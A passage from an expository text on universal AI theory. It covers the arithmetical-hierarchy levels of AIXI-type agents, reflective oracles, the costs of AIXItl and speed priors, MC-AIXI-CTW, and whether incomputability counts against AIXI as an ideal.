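of the time. Leike and Hutter accordingly require that $H_t(\varepsilon_t)/(t\varepsilon_t)$ tend to 0. With the weights $0.99^t$ and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, this ratio is about 0.69 at step one million and 0.0014 at step $10^{12}$. Some discount functions allow no such thresholds. If $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight grows in proportion to $t$, and no policy of any level is weakly asymptotically optimal.

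### How a tolerance makes BayesExp limit computable

Leike shows that BayesExp is Δ3. It makes three exact decisions that converging guesses may never settle. Both of its policies must break ties, and it must determine whether the information-seeking value exceeds $\varepsilon_t$. This does not prove that BayesExp lies above Δ2. Exact AIXI lies above Δ2 on the special machine with mirrored actions, but the proof may not carry over because BayesExp might be exploring at the decisive histories. Leike and Hutter list the question as open but expect that BayesExp is not limit computable.

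Leike and Hutter obtain a limit-computable agent by replacing the optimal policies with nearly optimal ones. When exploiting at step $t$, the new agent follows a policy within $2^{-t}$ of the best value under ξ. When exploring, it follows a policy within $\varepsilon_t/2$ of the best information-seeking value. Both tolerances tend to 0, so they can reuse Lattimore's proof to show that the new agent is weakly asymptotically optimal under the same condition on the thresholds.

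But they keep the exact test for starting an exploration phase, and conclude that the agent is limit computable because the information-seeking value is. If that value is exactly $\varepsilon_t$, approximations that converge to it can keep crossing the threshold forever. A tolerance fixes this step too. A machine with a halting oracle can compute the value to within $\varepsilon_t/4$ and explore if the result is above $3\varepsilon_t/4$. It then explores only when the true value is above $\varepsilon_t/2$, and exploits only when it is at most $\varepsilon_t$. If the exploring policy is within $\varepsilon_t/4$ of optimal, each phase still has an expected gain of more than $\varepsilon_t/4$ at its start. The estimated share of exploration grows by a factor of at most four and still tends to 0. To check whether it is mid-phase, the machine can repeat its finitely many earlier tests on the history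 so far. Anything it decides this way is Δ2.

No computable agent is weakly asymptotically optimal in this class, because in the environment that rewards only deviations from the agent's policy, the agent's value is always 0 while the best value is 1. Δ2 is therefore the lowest possible Δ level for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent.

### Oracles that may flip a coin

AIXI doesn't belong to its own class of hypotheses, since those are lower semicomputable and AIXI isn't computable. *Reflective Oracles: A Foundation for Classical Game Theory* (Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, 2015) introduced reflective oracles, which avoid this mismatch. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that flip coins and may consult the same oracle. Each query specifies a machine $T$, an input $x$ and a rational number $p$, and the question is whether $T$ outputs 1 on $x$ with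 probability greater than $p$.

| Behaviour of T on $x$ | Answer |
|---|---|
| outputs 1 with probability above $p$ | 1 |
| outputs 0 with probability above $1-p$ | 0 |
| neither | 1 or 0, possibly at random |

The last row prevents contradictions. Consider a machine that queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the machine would always output 0, and the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would also be wrong. If the oracle answers by flipping a fair coin, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the last row permits any answer. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein note in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) that the oracle must flip a fair coin for this machine.

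The last row also covers machines that sometimes get stuck. Suppose T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 for $p$ below 0.3 and 0 for $p$ above 0.5, but any answer is allowed in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the answers must change from 1 to 0 at a single cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.4, a binary search finds it, and we can treat T as outputting 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This distributes the missing probability between the two outputs and turns the semimeasure into a probability measure. With more than two output symbols, each symbol has its own cutoff, and the cutoffs must add up to 1.

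### A reflective oracle that a program can approach

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano used a fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, but the theorem gives no way to find one. Their proof also left it unclear whether any reflective oracle belongs to the arithmetical hierarchy. Leike and colleagues proved that one is limit computable, and Wyeth and colleagues extended this result to the stricter definition and to any finite set of output symbols.

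The proof lists all queries in order and searches through partial oracles. A partial oracle at depth $k$ assigns to each of the first $k$ queries a probability of answering 1, chosen from the multiples of $2^{-k}$. To test it, a program runs the machines in these queries for $k$ steps on all possible coin flips. Whenever a machine consults the oracle, the program uses the partial oracle's probabilities, reduced slightly to allow for rounding. It abandons any run that makes a query beyond the first $k$. This gives lower bounds on the machines' output probabilities. If a lower bound contradicts one of the partial oracle's answers, the program rejects that partial oracle. Otherwise, it goes on to depth $k+1$, where the probabilities may change by at most $2^{-k-1}$. If every extension fails, it goes back and tries another branch.

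The search always has a branch to follow, because rounding the values of a true reflective oracle produces partial oracles that pass every test. Each depth has only finitely many candidates, so the program returns to each depth only finitely often and its choice there eventually settles. The settled choices converge to an oracle O. If a machine outputs 1 with probability above $p$, the lower bound on that probability exceeds $p$ at some depth, and from then on the tests force the answer 1. A similar argument covers the answer 0, so O is reflective.

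In 1972, Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare proved that every infinite tree with finitely many branches at each point and a computable test for dead ends has an infinite path that is "low". This means that the halting problem for machines that consult the path is no harder than the ordinary halting problem. The tree in this search meets those conditions, so some reflective oracle is low, and machines that consult it can't decide whether ordinary programs halt.

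Leike and colleagues prove that no single machine can decide the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Suppose one could, and give it the limit-computable oracle O. A machine could then use the answers about halting to calculate O's probabilities instead of consulting O for them. We could therefore build a machine that calculates what O would answer about the machine's output, then outputs the opposite. This machine is deterministic, so O would have to report its output correctly, which is a contradiction.

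Some reflective oracles are halting oracles, although the result above has been summarised as a proof that they are not. Wyeth and colleagues point out that if a machine never outputs anything, the oracle's answers about it are unconstrained, and that any consistent choice of these answers extends to a complete reflective oracle. The answers can therefore encode the halting problem, or a set outside the arithmetical hierarchy, so the level of an agent with a reflective oracle depends on which oracle it uses.

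### Exactly optimal and limit computable

The new class of environments consists of all machines that consult a fixed limit-computable reflective oracle O, which distributes any probability a machine leaves unassigned. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains every computable environment that never ends, and that all its members have limit-computable conditional probabilities.

The class also contains a mixture of all its members. This isn't automatic, because the environments now specify the probability of the next percept given the history, and Leike notes that a mixture of lower semicomputable environments of this kind may not be lower semicomputable. The obstacle is again division by the probability of the past. To get around it, a machine with access to its own code queries O for its own completed predictions on shorter histories and divides by these. O distributes any probability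 still missing after the next step. For each environment in the class, the resulting mixture assigns at least a fixed positive fraction of that environment's probability, as ξ does for its own class.

For every environment in the class, including this mixture, Leike and colleagues construct an optimal policy that a machine can follow by consulting O. They assume that the tail sums $\Gamma_t$ are computable. No environment in the class ends, so the machine can compute values to any accuracy by looking far enough ahead. To choose between α and β after $h$, it considers a machine T that outputs 1 with probability

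$$\frac{V^*(h\alpha) - V^*(h\beta) + 1}{2}$$

and 0 otherwise, and asks O whether this probability is above 1/2. The agent takes α if the answer is 1 and β if it is 0. If the values are 0.7 and 0.6, the probability is 0.55 and the answer must be 1. In a tie, the probability is exactly 1/2 and O may answer at random, but either action is then optimal. The agent never has to find out whether there was a tie.

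Because O is limit computable, a program can converge to this policy's action probabilities. The policy is exactly optimal, yet it lies at Δ2, one level below the upper bound for exact AIXI. In the environment that makes exact AINU Π2-hard, a failed search ends the environment and makes α slightly worse. With this policy, O would supply percepts after the failed search, so one can no longer necessarily tell from the values whether every search succeeds.

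Leike and colleagues remark that a machine with O typically can't follow a deterministic optimal policy, although one always exists. A deterministic optimal policy can still be limit computable. A machine with a halting oracle can compute the random policy's probability of α to within 1/4, then take α if the result is above 1/2 and β otherwise. The action it takes always has positive probability under the random policy, and since that policy is optimal, it gives positive probability only to optimal actions.

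Two other agents reach the same level with this oracle. Thompson sampling draws an environment according to the agent's current beliefs, follows an optimal policy for it over an effective horizon, and then draws again. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is limit computable if the prior weights are computable and add up to 1. If a program can only approximate the weights from below, they may add up to less than 1, and a draw may not return any environment. Self-AIXI predicts its own future actions with a mixture of policies instead of planning them, and takes the action with the highest value under that prediction. The same paper gives a version that a machine can run by consulting O, so that version is also limit computable.

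The table lists the upper bounds for agents with fixed goals. The reflective agent's level assumes a limit-computable oracle.

| Agent | Exact version | With a tolerance | What sets the level of the exact version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge-seeking, finite lifetime | Δ3 | Δ2 | ties |
| Knowledge-seeking, infinite horizon, Leike's bounds | Δ4 | Δ3 | ties and the limit over horizons |
| Knowledge-seeking, each step's gain discounted | Δ3 | Δ2 | ties |
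| BayesExp | Δ3 | Δ2 | ties and the test for exploring |
| Reward-seeking with a reflective oracle | Δ2 | Δ2 | the oracle |

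## What do the computable versions cost?

No program can compute AIXI's actions, however long it runs. Several computable substitutes exist. Each replaces the mixture ξ, the search for the best plan, or both, and gives up one of AIXI's guarantees. Most of them would still need longer than the age of the universe to choose a single action. Faster hardware, a better algorithm or a narrower problem can help a slow program, but can't make AIXI computable.

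### Planning in a known environment

Planning can require a lot of computation even for an agent that has nothing left to learn. The amount depends on how much of the past matters for the future.

In a Markov decision process, the latest percept contains everything relevant to what comes next. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning in such a process is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by some fixed power of the input's size. P-complete problems are among the hardest in this class, so using many processors probably doesn't speed them up very much.

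In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent's observations may leave the true state uncertain, so the best action can depend on the whole history. Deciding whether some policy has an expected reward above a given threshold is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is finite and no longer than the description of the process. A program can do this with a polynomial amount of memory, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable when the horizon is infinite.

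With discounting, this undecidability comes only from values that lie exactly on the threshold. A truncated look-ahead computes the best value to any accuracy, so a program can confirm that the value exceeds the threshold whenever it does. Similarly, for AIMU, exact choices can be uncomputable although nearly optimal ones are computable. Without discounting, truncation no longer works, and even approximating the best value is undecidable in general.

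A small example shows how fast the look-ahead grows. Let the discount weights be $0.99^t$, and suppose the agent may ignore 5 per cent of the remaining weight. It then has to look 299 steps ahead, since $0.99^{299}$ is the first power below 0.05. With two actions and four percepts, each step multiplies the number of histories by eight, which gives

$$8^{299} \approx 10^{270}$$

histories. A computer that checked $10^{18}$ histories a second since the Big Bang would have got through about $4 \times 10^{35}$ of them. It wouldn't need much memory, because it can follow one history at a time and keep a running value for each step.

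If the same environment were a Markov decision process, the program could work backwards from the last step and store only the best value for each of the four possible latest percepts. Each step back takes 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 multiplications, so computing the whole plan takes 9,568. AIXI can't use this shortcut, because under ξ any two histories may give different probabilities for future percepts.

### Cutting off the slow hypotheses

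The most direct way to make AIXI computable is to limit its hypotheses. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, first considers a mixture of only those environments that have a program of at most $l$ bits and need at most $t$ steps of computation. There are about $2^l$ such programs, so choosing an action takes about

$$2^l \cdot t \cdot (\text{number of histories within the horizon})$$

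steps. With $l$ = 100, $t = 10^6$ and the horizon of 299 steps, that is about $10^{306}$. This agent gives up the guarantee of learning every computable environment and keeps it only for environments within the two limits.

Hutter treats the limited mixture only as a first attempt and rejects it, although the forum LessWrong defines AIXItl, the best-known computable version of AIXI, in roughly this way. The agent is sure to do well only compared with agents that also plan by exhaustive search, which are weak. In chess, for example, it would match any program that examines every continuation for $t$ steps, but Hutter points out that such a program plays very poorly for reasonable $t$.

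### How AIXItl works

Hutter's second construction, the actual AIXItl, limits the agent's policies instead of its hypotheses. Each candidate policy is a program $p$ that reads the history at each time step and outputs an action and an estimate of the expected reward under ξ if $p$ chooses all actions from then on. Hutter calls a candidate a valid approximation if its estimate never exceeds the true expected reward, whatever the history. AIXItl limits the length of candidates to $l$, their computation time per step to $t$, and the length of proofs to $l_P$.

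1. Generate all strings of up to $l_P$ bits and check whether each is a proof, in some fixed formal system, that a program $p$ is valid. Keep every $p$ for which there is such a proof.
2. Discard the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. Modify the remaining programs so that each stops after $t$ steps of computation. If a program has produced no output by then, set its claim to 0 and its action to anything.
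4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest claim, receive the next percept, and return to item 4.

The agent carries out the first three items only once, before it starts to act.

Without the proofs, a program that always output the highest possible claim would win at every step. The proofs are possible because the expected reward, before division by the probability of the past, is lower semicomputable. A candidate can run some of the hypotheses in ξ for a limited time, add up the rewards it finds, and output the sum as its claim. The sum never exceeds the true value. Leaving out the division doesn't change the order of the claims.

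This design keeps slow hypotheses that a time limit on the mixture would exclude. Suppose the environment depends on the digits of π, and the shortest program for them is slow. The mixture ξ gives that program a large weight. If a candidate contains a longer but faster program and a proof that both print the same digits, it can include the short program's weight in its claim without running the short program. Hutter gives the digits of π as an example of this advantage.

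### What AIXItl costs

Each action takes on the order of $2^l \cdot t$ steps. If $l$ is 100 bits, which is only enough for 12 characters of ordinary text, and $t$ is $10^6$, this is about $1.3 \times 10^{36}$ steps. A computer that performed $10^{18}$ steps a second would take 40 billion years, about three times the age of the universe, to choose one action.

The proof search adds on the order of $l_P \cdot 2^{l_P}$ steps to this. A proof that $p$ is valid has to include $p$, so $l_P$ must be larger than $l$, and Hutter expects it to be much larger. If $l_P$ is 1,000, the search takes about $10^{304}$ steps, as many as the agent would need to choose some $10^{268}$ actions.

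Better hardware makes little difference to this exponential. Genewein and colleagues report that the computation used in the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Fourfold growth adds two bits to $l$ each year. A computer with $10^{18}$ steps a second can run every program of 40 bits for $10^6$ steps in about a second. If fourfold growth continued, computers would need another 480 years of it to do the same for programs of 1,000 bits.

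Hutter would have preferred an agent that needs only $t$ steps and is at least as good as every other agent limited to $t$ steps, but he warns that such an agent may not exist. He suggests replacing the blind search for candidates with cleverer methods, such as genetic algorithms or better theorem provers, but concedes that this seems to move the problem of AI to a different level without solving it.

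### What AIXItl is optimal among

Hutter's main theorem follows almost directly from the construction. After every history, AIXItl's highest claim is at least as large as the claim of any program that has at most $l$ bits, needs at most $t$ steps per action, and has a proof of validity of at most $l_P$ bits. In that sense Hutter calls AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such program. The abstract of Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, compares AIXItl with all agents within the limits $t$ and $l$ and doesn't mention the proof condition.

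That condition excludes many good programs. A chess program may play very well by rules of thumb but have no way to calculate a lower bound on its expected reward under ξ. The only value it can safely report is 0, so a much weaker program that reports 0.1 takes precedence over it. Hutter doubts that very capable programs can find good actions without some justification, but he accepts that the justification may not translate into an estimate of this particular value. Other programs may be valid but have no proof of validity within $l_P$ bits, or no proof at all.

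The theorem also compares claims, and a high claim doesn't guarantee a high reward. Suppose that action α always gives reward 0.2 and β always gives reward 1, that ξ assigns this a probability of almost 1, and that the discount weights are $0.9^t$. Program A plans to take α once and β from then on, which has value 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92. Program B plans to take α forever, which has value 0.2.

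| | A's claim | B's claim | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| first step | 0.8 | 0.2 | α, from A |
| every later step | 0.1 | 0.2 | α, from B |

Every claim in the table is valid, because a claim is allowed to be too low. If A and B are the only candidates, the agent takes α forever and its value is 0.2, although its highest claim at the first step was 0.8. So AIXItl as a whole can violate the condition it imposes on its candidates. Hutter raises the related worry that candidates must be able to continue strategies that other candidates started, which is hard in the middle of a chess game.

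A stricter condition on the candidates would prevent this. Each candidate's claim could never exceed the expected value of its next reward plus its own next claim, properly discounted. The agent always switches to a claim at least as high as the one it leaves, so the highest claim would also meet this condition. Applying the condition at each step shows that AIXItl would then receive at least its highest claim in expectation.

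### When AIXItl approaches AIXI

Hutter expected in 2000 that AIXItl would converge to AIXI "in a sense" as the limits grow. For a single fixed history, one can prove that the values converge. Some program stores AIXI's plan for the next $m$ steps as a table and calculates its claim by running the approximation of ξ from below for $k$ stages. For any margin δ > 0, this claim is within δ of the best possible value if $m$ and $k$ are large enough. Once the limits are large enough for this program and the proof of its validity, AIXItl's highest claim is also within δ of the best value. The winning candidate is valid, so its true value is at least as high as its claim, and its action loses at most δ. The actions may not converge, because two actions with exactly equal value may keep changing places as the limits grow.

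This argument requires a formal system that can prove that approximations from below stay below their limit. Ordinary arithmetic is strong enough. In a system that can't prove this, the list of candidates might only ever contain programs with a claim of 0, even with higher resource limits.

The system must also never prove that an invalid program is valid. Otherwise, a program that always claimed the maximum value could get onto the list and be chosen at every step. In an inconsistent system every statement has a proof, so the list would contain every program.

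No formal system that proves only true statements can prove the validity of every valid program. For each $n$, consider a program whose claim is 0 until program $n$ has halted and 2 afterwards, where 2 is more than any possible value. This program is valid exactly when program $n$ never halts. If the system could prove every such case, a search through its proofs would decide the halting problem. Convergence needs only one provably valid program with a good enough claim for each margin, but for fixed limits the best valid programs may be ones the system can't prove valid.

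With fixed limits, AIXItl is a computable policy, so it lacks AIXI's optimality under ξ and receives no reward in the environment that rewards only deviations from AIXItl's actions. By another part of Hutter's theorem, AIXItl's program needs only on the order of $\log(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$ bits. The earlier lower bound on program length implies that a policy with a short program must have a considerable loss somewhere along its own histories. The largest such loss therefore falls no faster than some fixed power of $1/(l \cdot t \cdot l_P)$, while the running time per action grows like $2^l$.

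### Priors that penalise slow programs

AIXItl has fixed limits on length and time. A speed prior has no fixed limit and instead gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the first one in 2002 as a computable alternative to Solomonoff's prior M. It uses a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase $i$, FAST runs every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits for $2^{i-|p|}$ steps, so in phase 10 a program of 3 bits gets 128 steps and a program of 10 bits gets one. Schmidhuber's prior is

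$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the inner sum runs over the programs that print x in phase $i$.

Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, show that this equals, up to a constant factor, a sum over all programs $p$ that print x, and they define a second prior of a similar form:

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{\tau(p,x)}, \qquad S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{\tau(p,x)}.$$

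Here τ(p, x) is the number of steps $p$ needs to print x. In $S_{Kt}$, doubling the running time reduces a program's contribution as much as adding one bit to its length. In $S_{\text{Fast}}$, length counts twice, so adding one bit reduces the contribution as much as quadrupling the running time. The next table compares the contributions of two programs that print the same string.

| Program | M | $S_{Kt}$ | $S_{\text{Fast}}$ |
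|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits, 1,000,000 steps | $9.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $9.5 \times 10^{-13}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-19}$ |
| 30 bits, 100 steps | $9.3 \times 10^{-10}$ | $9.3 \times 10^{-12}$ | $8.7 \times 10^{-21}$ |

Only $S_{Kt}$ gives more weight to the faster program here. Under $S_{\text{Fast}}$, that program's ten extra bits outweigh its running time being 10,000 times shorter.

Penalizing running time makes these priors computable. Under M, an unfinished input may still add its full weight at any time. Under $S_{Kt}$, inputs that need more than $T$ steps to print x together contribute at most $1/T$, so a program can stop when $1/T$ is small compared with the sum it has found.

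### How long a speed prior takes to compute

Filan and colleagues give the first bounds on the time needed to approximate the two priors to within a fixed percentage. For $S_{\text{Fast}}$, the time is at most exponential in the length of $x$. The phases after phase $k$ add at most $2^{-k}$ in total, and the first $k$ phases take $(k-1)\,2^{k+1} + 2$ steps. Since $S_{\text{Fast}}(x)$ can be nearly as small as $2^{-2|x|}$, the program needs about $2|x|$ phases. A string of 20 random bits needs about 40 phases and $10^{14}$ steps, even ignoring some smaller factors.

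Their bound for $S_{Kt}$ is doubly exponential. $S_{Kt}(x)$ can be nearly as small as $2^{-|x|}$, so for 20 random bits the program must run computations of about $2^{20}$, or a million, steps. In a million steps a machine can read up to a million bits of input, and there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ inputs of that length.

Neither prior is computable in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues prove this with the same kind of adversarial sequence used to show that M is uncomputable. If a program could approximate $S_{Kt}$ to within 10 per cent in polynomial time, the value $S_{Kt}$ assigns to the sequence's first $n$ bits would be at most $0.55^n$. But some program $p$ would then print the sequence in polynomial time, say the first $n$ bits in $n^3$ steps, so their value would be at least $2^{-|p|}/n^3$. If $p$ is 1,000 bits long, the bounds contradict each other from about bit 1,195 on. The same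 argument works for $S_{\text{Fast}}$, with $2^{-2|p|}$ in place of $2^{-|p|}$.

Sequences that a program can print in polynomial time take less time to predict, because the prior's value stays comparatively large and a few phases are enough. Filan and colleagues show that for these sequences $S_{\text{Fast}}$ takes only polynomial time and $S_{Kt}$ takes exponential time. They leave open how much the gap between the upper and lower bounds can be narrowed.

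### What a speed prior can still learn

Let a predictor always guess the bit that the prior considers more likely. The argument that limited M to $|p|$ errors carries over, with an extra term for the running time. If a program $p$ prints the first $n$ bits of the sequence in $f(n)$ steps, the number of errors among these bits is at most

$$|p| + \log_2 f(n)$$

with $S_{Kt}$. For a program of 500 bits and $f(n) = n^3$, this allows 560 errors in the first million bits. With M, the bound is 500 errors for the whole infinite sequence. With $S_{\text{Fast}}$, it is about 1,060 errors in the first million bits, plus a constant.

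So the speed priors lose the guarantee that errors eventually stop on every computable sequence. If printing the first $n$ bits takes $2^n$ steps, the bound exceeds $n$, so even a predictor that is wrong every time satisfies it.

For random sequences, Filan and colleagues compare the predictor with one that knows the true probabilities. If a program can estimate these probabilities to within a constant factor in polynomial time, the $S_{Kt}$ predictor's extra loss over $n$ steps grows at most like $\sqrt{n \log n}$, so the average extra loss per step tends to 0. They have not proved this for $S_{\text{Fast}}$ and suspect that it is false. A program that prints $n$ fair coin flips needs about $n$ bits, and because $S_{\text{Fast}}$ counts length twice, it gives the flips a value near $2^{-2n}$ instead of $2^{-n}$. Their method then gives only a bound on the extra loss that grows in proportion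 to $n$.

| Prior | Time, worst case | Time on polynomial-time sequences | Errors on polynomial-time sequences | Bound for random sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | no program | no program | finitely many | yes |
| $S_{Kt}$ | at most doubly exponential | at most exponential | grow at most like $\log n$ | yes, if estimable in polynomial time |
| $S_{\text{Fast}}$ | at most exponential | at most polynomial | grow at most like $\log n$ | none known |

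Fixing limits on the sources in advance makes it possible to build a predictor that always runs in polynomial time. Vladimir Vovk constructed one in 1989 for sources whose probabilities a program can calculate within a chosen polynomial time while reading only a logarithmic number of bits from a description of the source. Filan and colleagues point out that choosing one polynomial excludes every source that needs a larger one. A speed prior covers the sources for every polynomial, but computing it takes more than polynomial time.

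An agent that used a speed prior in place of ξ would still have to plan, and with a horizon of 299 steps it would need values of the prior for about $10^{270}$ histories.

### MC-AIXI-CTW

Hutter judged in 2000 that AIXItl could be implemented directly "at best" for toy environments. He also suggested scaling AIXI down by restricting ξ to simpler models, such as finite automata. In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and others published MC-AIXI-CTW, which takes this second approach. It replaces both of AIXI's uncomputable or infeasible parts, and was the first approximation of AIXI to learn several different games from scratch.

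First, context tree weighting (the "CTW" in the name) replaces ξ. It encodes actions and percepts as bits and considers only models in which the next bit depends on at most the last D bits. Each model is a tree that specifies how many recent bits matter in each situation. The number of trees grows from 2 for D = 1 to 26 for D = 3 and about $10^{181}$ for D = 10, yet a program can calculate the exact weighted average of all their predictions with little computation.

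To see how, let $s$ be a context, which means a string of the most recent bits. The program stores how often 0 and 1 have followed $s$. It calculates the probability $P_{KT}(s)$ of all the bits that followed $s$, on the assumption that older bits don't matter. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, this calculation gives the next 0 a probability of $(a + \frac12)/(a + b + 1)$. The weighted average is then

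$$P(s) = \tfrac12 P_{KT}(s) + \tfrac12 P(s0)\,P(s1),$$

where $s0$ and $s1$ are the contexts that go back one bit further. The first half stands for all models that stop at $s$, the second for all models that look further back. At depth D, $P(s)$ is simply $P_{KT}(s)$. A new bit changes only the contexts that match the recent past, so for D = 10 the program updates 11 numbers to adjust the weights of $10^{181}$ models.

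Monte Carlo tree search (the "MC") replaces the exhaustive look-ahead. The agent samples possible futures from its model. In each one, it favors actions that earned high rewards in earlier simulations, but it also tries actions it has rarely simulated. After a fixed number of simulations, it takes the action with the highest average reward.

In the example with two actions and four percepts, each action takes one bit and each percept takes two, so with D = 30 the model conditions on the last ten time steps. A simulated future of 299 steps contains 598 percept bits and requires about 18,500 updates. A thousand simulations therefore take fewer than 20 million updates, whereas the exhaustive look-ahead had $10^{270}$ histories to evaluate.

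The test problems included small mazes, tic-tac-toe, biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker (played with three cards) and a version of Pacman in which the agent sees only part of the maze. The agent didn't know the rules of any of them and learned from rewards alone. It came close to the best possible reward on the smaller problems. It improved with experience on Pacman but didn't reach perfect play.

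Both replacements lose a guarantee. AIXI's mixture learns every computable environment, while context tree weighting learns only those with a short memory. For example, a very short program can print a sequence with a 1 after every thousand zeros, so M makes only a few errors on it. Context tree weighting with D = 30 uses only the last 30 bits, which are all zeros before each 1 and almost everywhere else, so it misses every 1.

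Tree search finds the best plan under the model only in the limit of infinitely many simulations. If the only reward follows one of about a million possible 20-action sequences, 1,000 random simulations have about a one in a thousand chance of finding it. If they miss it, the agent has no reason to prefer the first action of that sequence.

### From grid worlds to the systems of 2026

In the textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt still use context tree weighting to update beliefs and Monte Carlo tree search to plan. The blog post *Approximating Solomonoff Induction* (2024) also names context tree weighting and a generalisation of it as reasonably effective substitutes for the Solomonoff part of AIXI. Self-AIXI removes the exhaustive look-ahead but keeps an uncomputable mixture.

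Experiments with other universal agents have been small. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) reports tests on grids of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 cells. One agent, Inq, explores enough to approach the best possible value in every environment of its class, and it outperformed BayesExp and an agent based on Thompson sampling. But Catt and his co-authors also prove that any agent with this guarantee eventually becomes incapacitated, because it has to try everything, including traps. Their agent Mentee gives up the guarantee and explores only by following a mentor. On a 10 × 10 grid with traps, it did better than the agents that kept the guarantee.

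Catt argues that steady improvement of AIXI's approximations will eventually produce practical general intelligence. The grid worlds are weak evidence for this, since they are far smaller than Pacman. The thesis also describes a different approach, in which the agent chooses short strings of internal symbols and a large language model decodes them into actions, such as chess moves. Likelier actions have shorter strings. This gives very different tasks a common set of actions.

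*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a finite part of its environment's computation, so the agent's capacity is always smaller than the environment's. The agent gives up AIXI's goal as well as its optimality. Instead of maximising an external reward, it seeks interactivity, which is high when its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. The definition of interactivity uses the lengths of shortest programs, which are uncomputable, so the experiments substitute a neural network's prediction error. Deep nonlinear networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks reached higher levels as they grew.

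The most capable systems of 2026 rely on large trained models, not on a search through all short programs, and they don't descend from MC-AIXI-CTW. Genewein and colleagues cite runs in which AI systems constructed a proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, and translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The systems' developers published many of these results themselves. None comes with a bound on how far the value of the system's choices under ξ falls below the best possible.

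## Does incomputability count against AIXI as an ideal?

Everyone who uses AIXI as an ideal accepts that no program can implement it. People disagree about how far from computable an ideal can be and still be useful, and about whether computable approximations keep what made the ideal attractive. Some critics also object that AIXI isn't part of the world it acts in, a problem that is easy to confuse with incomputability.

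### Why draw the line at limit computability?

Leike and Hutter require an ideal agent to be limit computable so that it can guide practical research. They state this as a premise and don't argue for it further.

Requiring an ideal to be computable would exclude too much, because no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. An ideal learner therefore has to lie above Δ1. Allowing ideal policies above Δ2 would give up convergence. When an ideal policy is in Δ2, there is a program whose guesses eventually settle on the ideal action, whatever the history. Above Δ2, no program does this for every history.

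Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, doubts that this kind of convergence makes an ideal attainable. A predictor, like an agent, has to stop the approximation at some point each round. If the stopping rule is computable, the predictor loses the ideal's guarantees, as described earlier, and if the rule is incomputable, no program can follow it. Leike and Hutter could answer that they want the ideal only to guide research, not to provide an agent that anyone could run.

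But guidance doesn't seem to require limit computability either. Leike and Hutter say in the abstract of the same paper that AIXI is not limit computable, but in the introduction they say it has inspired some impressive applications, citing the work on MC-AIXI-CTW. The designers of MC-AIXI-CTW took from AIXI the plan of combining a mixture of models with a search for good actions, which is useful whether or not any program converges to AIXI's choices.

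A low level in the arithmetical hierarchy doesn't guarantee guidance either. For a fixed lifetime, AIXI's policy is a computable table, but nobody knows how to find its entries. AIXItl is also computable, but in the earlier example it needs 40 billion years to choose one action.

The criterion works better as a way of choosing between definitions. Exact AIXI has to recognise when two actions have equal value, although either would be an equally good choice. The iterative value W depends on whether an environment continues forever, even when the rewards at stake arrive in the next few steps. In both cases, the higher level comes from a requirement that has little to do with choosing good actions, and a small change to the definition removes it. So a level above Δ2 is a good reason to re-examine a definition, but not enough to reject the ideal behind it.

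### What Solomonoff thought incomputability buys

Ray Solomonoff knew from the start that his theory was incomputable. Sterkenburg points out that Solomonoff's 1964 paper already says so about one of its proposals, a mixture of all computable probability measures. Solomonoff came to regard incomputability as an unavoidable drawback of a prior that detects every computable pattern, and Putnam's argument supports this view.

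The price also buys a guarantee that doesn't assume that nature is computable. Suppose we charge a predictor $\log_2(1/p)$ bits whenever it gave probability $p$ to the bit that then occurred. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. Summed over a string x, M's loss is $\log_2(1/M(x))$. Since M(x) is at least $w$ times the probability that any given computable predictor assigns to x, where $w$ is that predictor's weight,

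$$\text{loss of M} \;\leq\; \text{loss of the predictor} + \log_2 \frac{1}{w}.$$

With a weight of $2^{-500}$, M never falls more than 500 bits behind, however long the sequence and whatever produced it.

This defence justifies using an incomputable prior, but not M in particular. Sterkenburg asks why someone who has given up computability shouldn't use the simpler mixture of all computable measures. That mixture is an ordinary probability measure, so unlike M it has no missing probability to explain, and it also learns every computable sequence.

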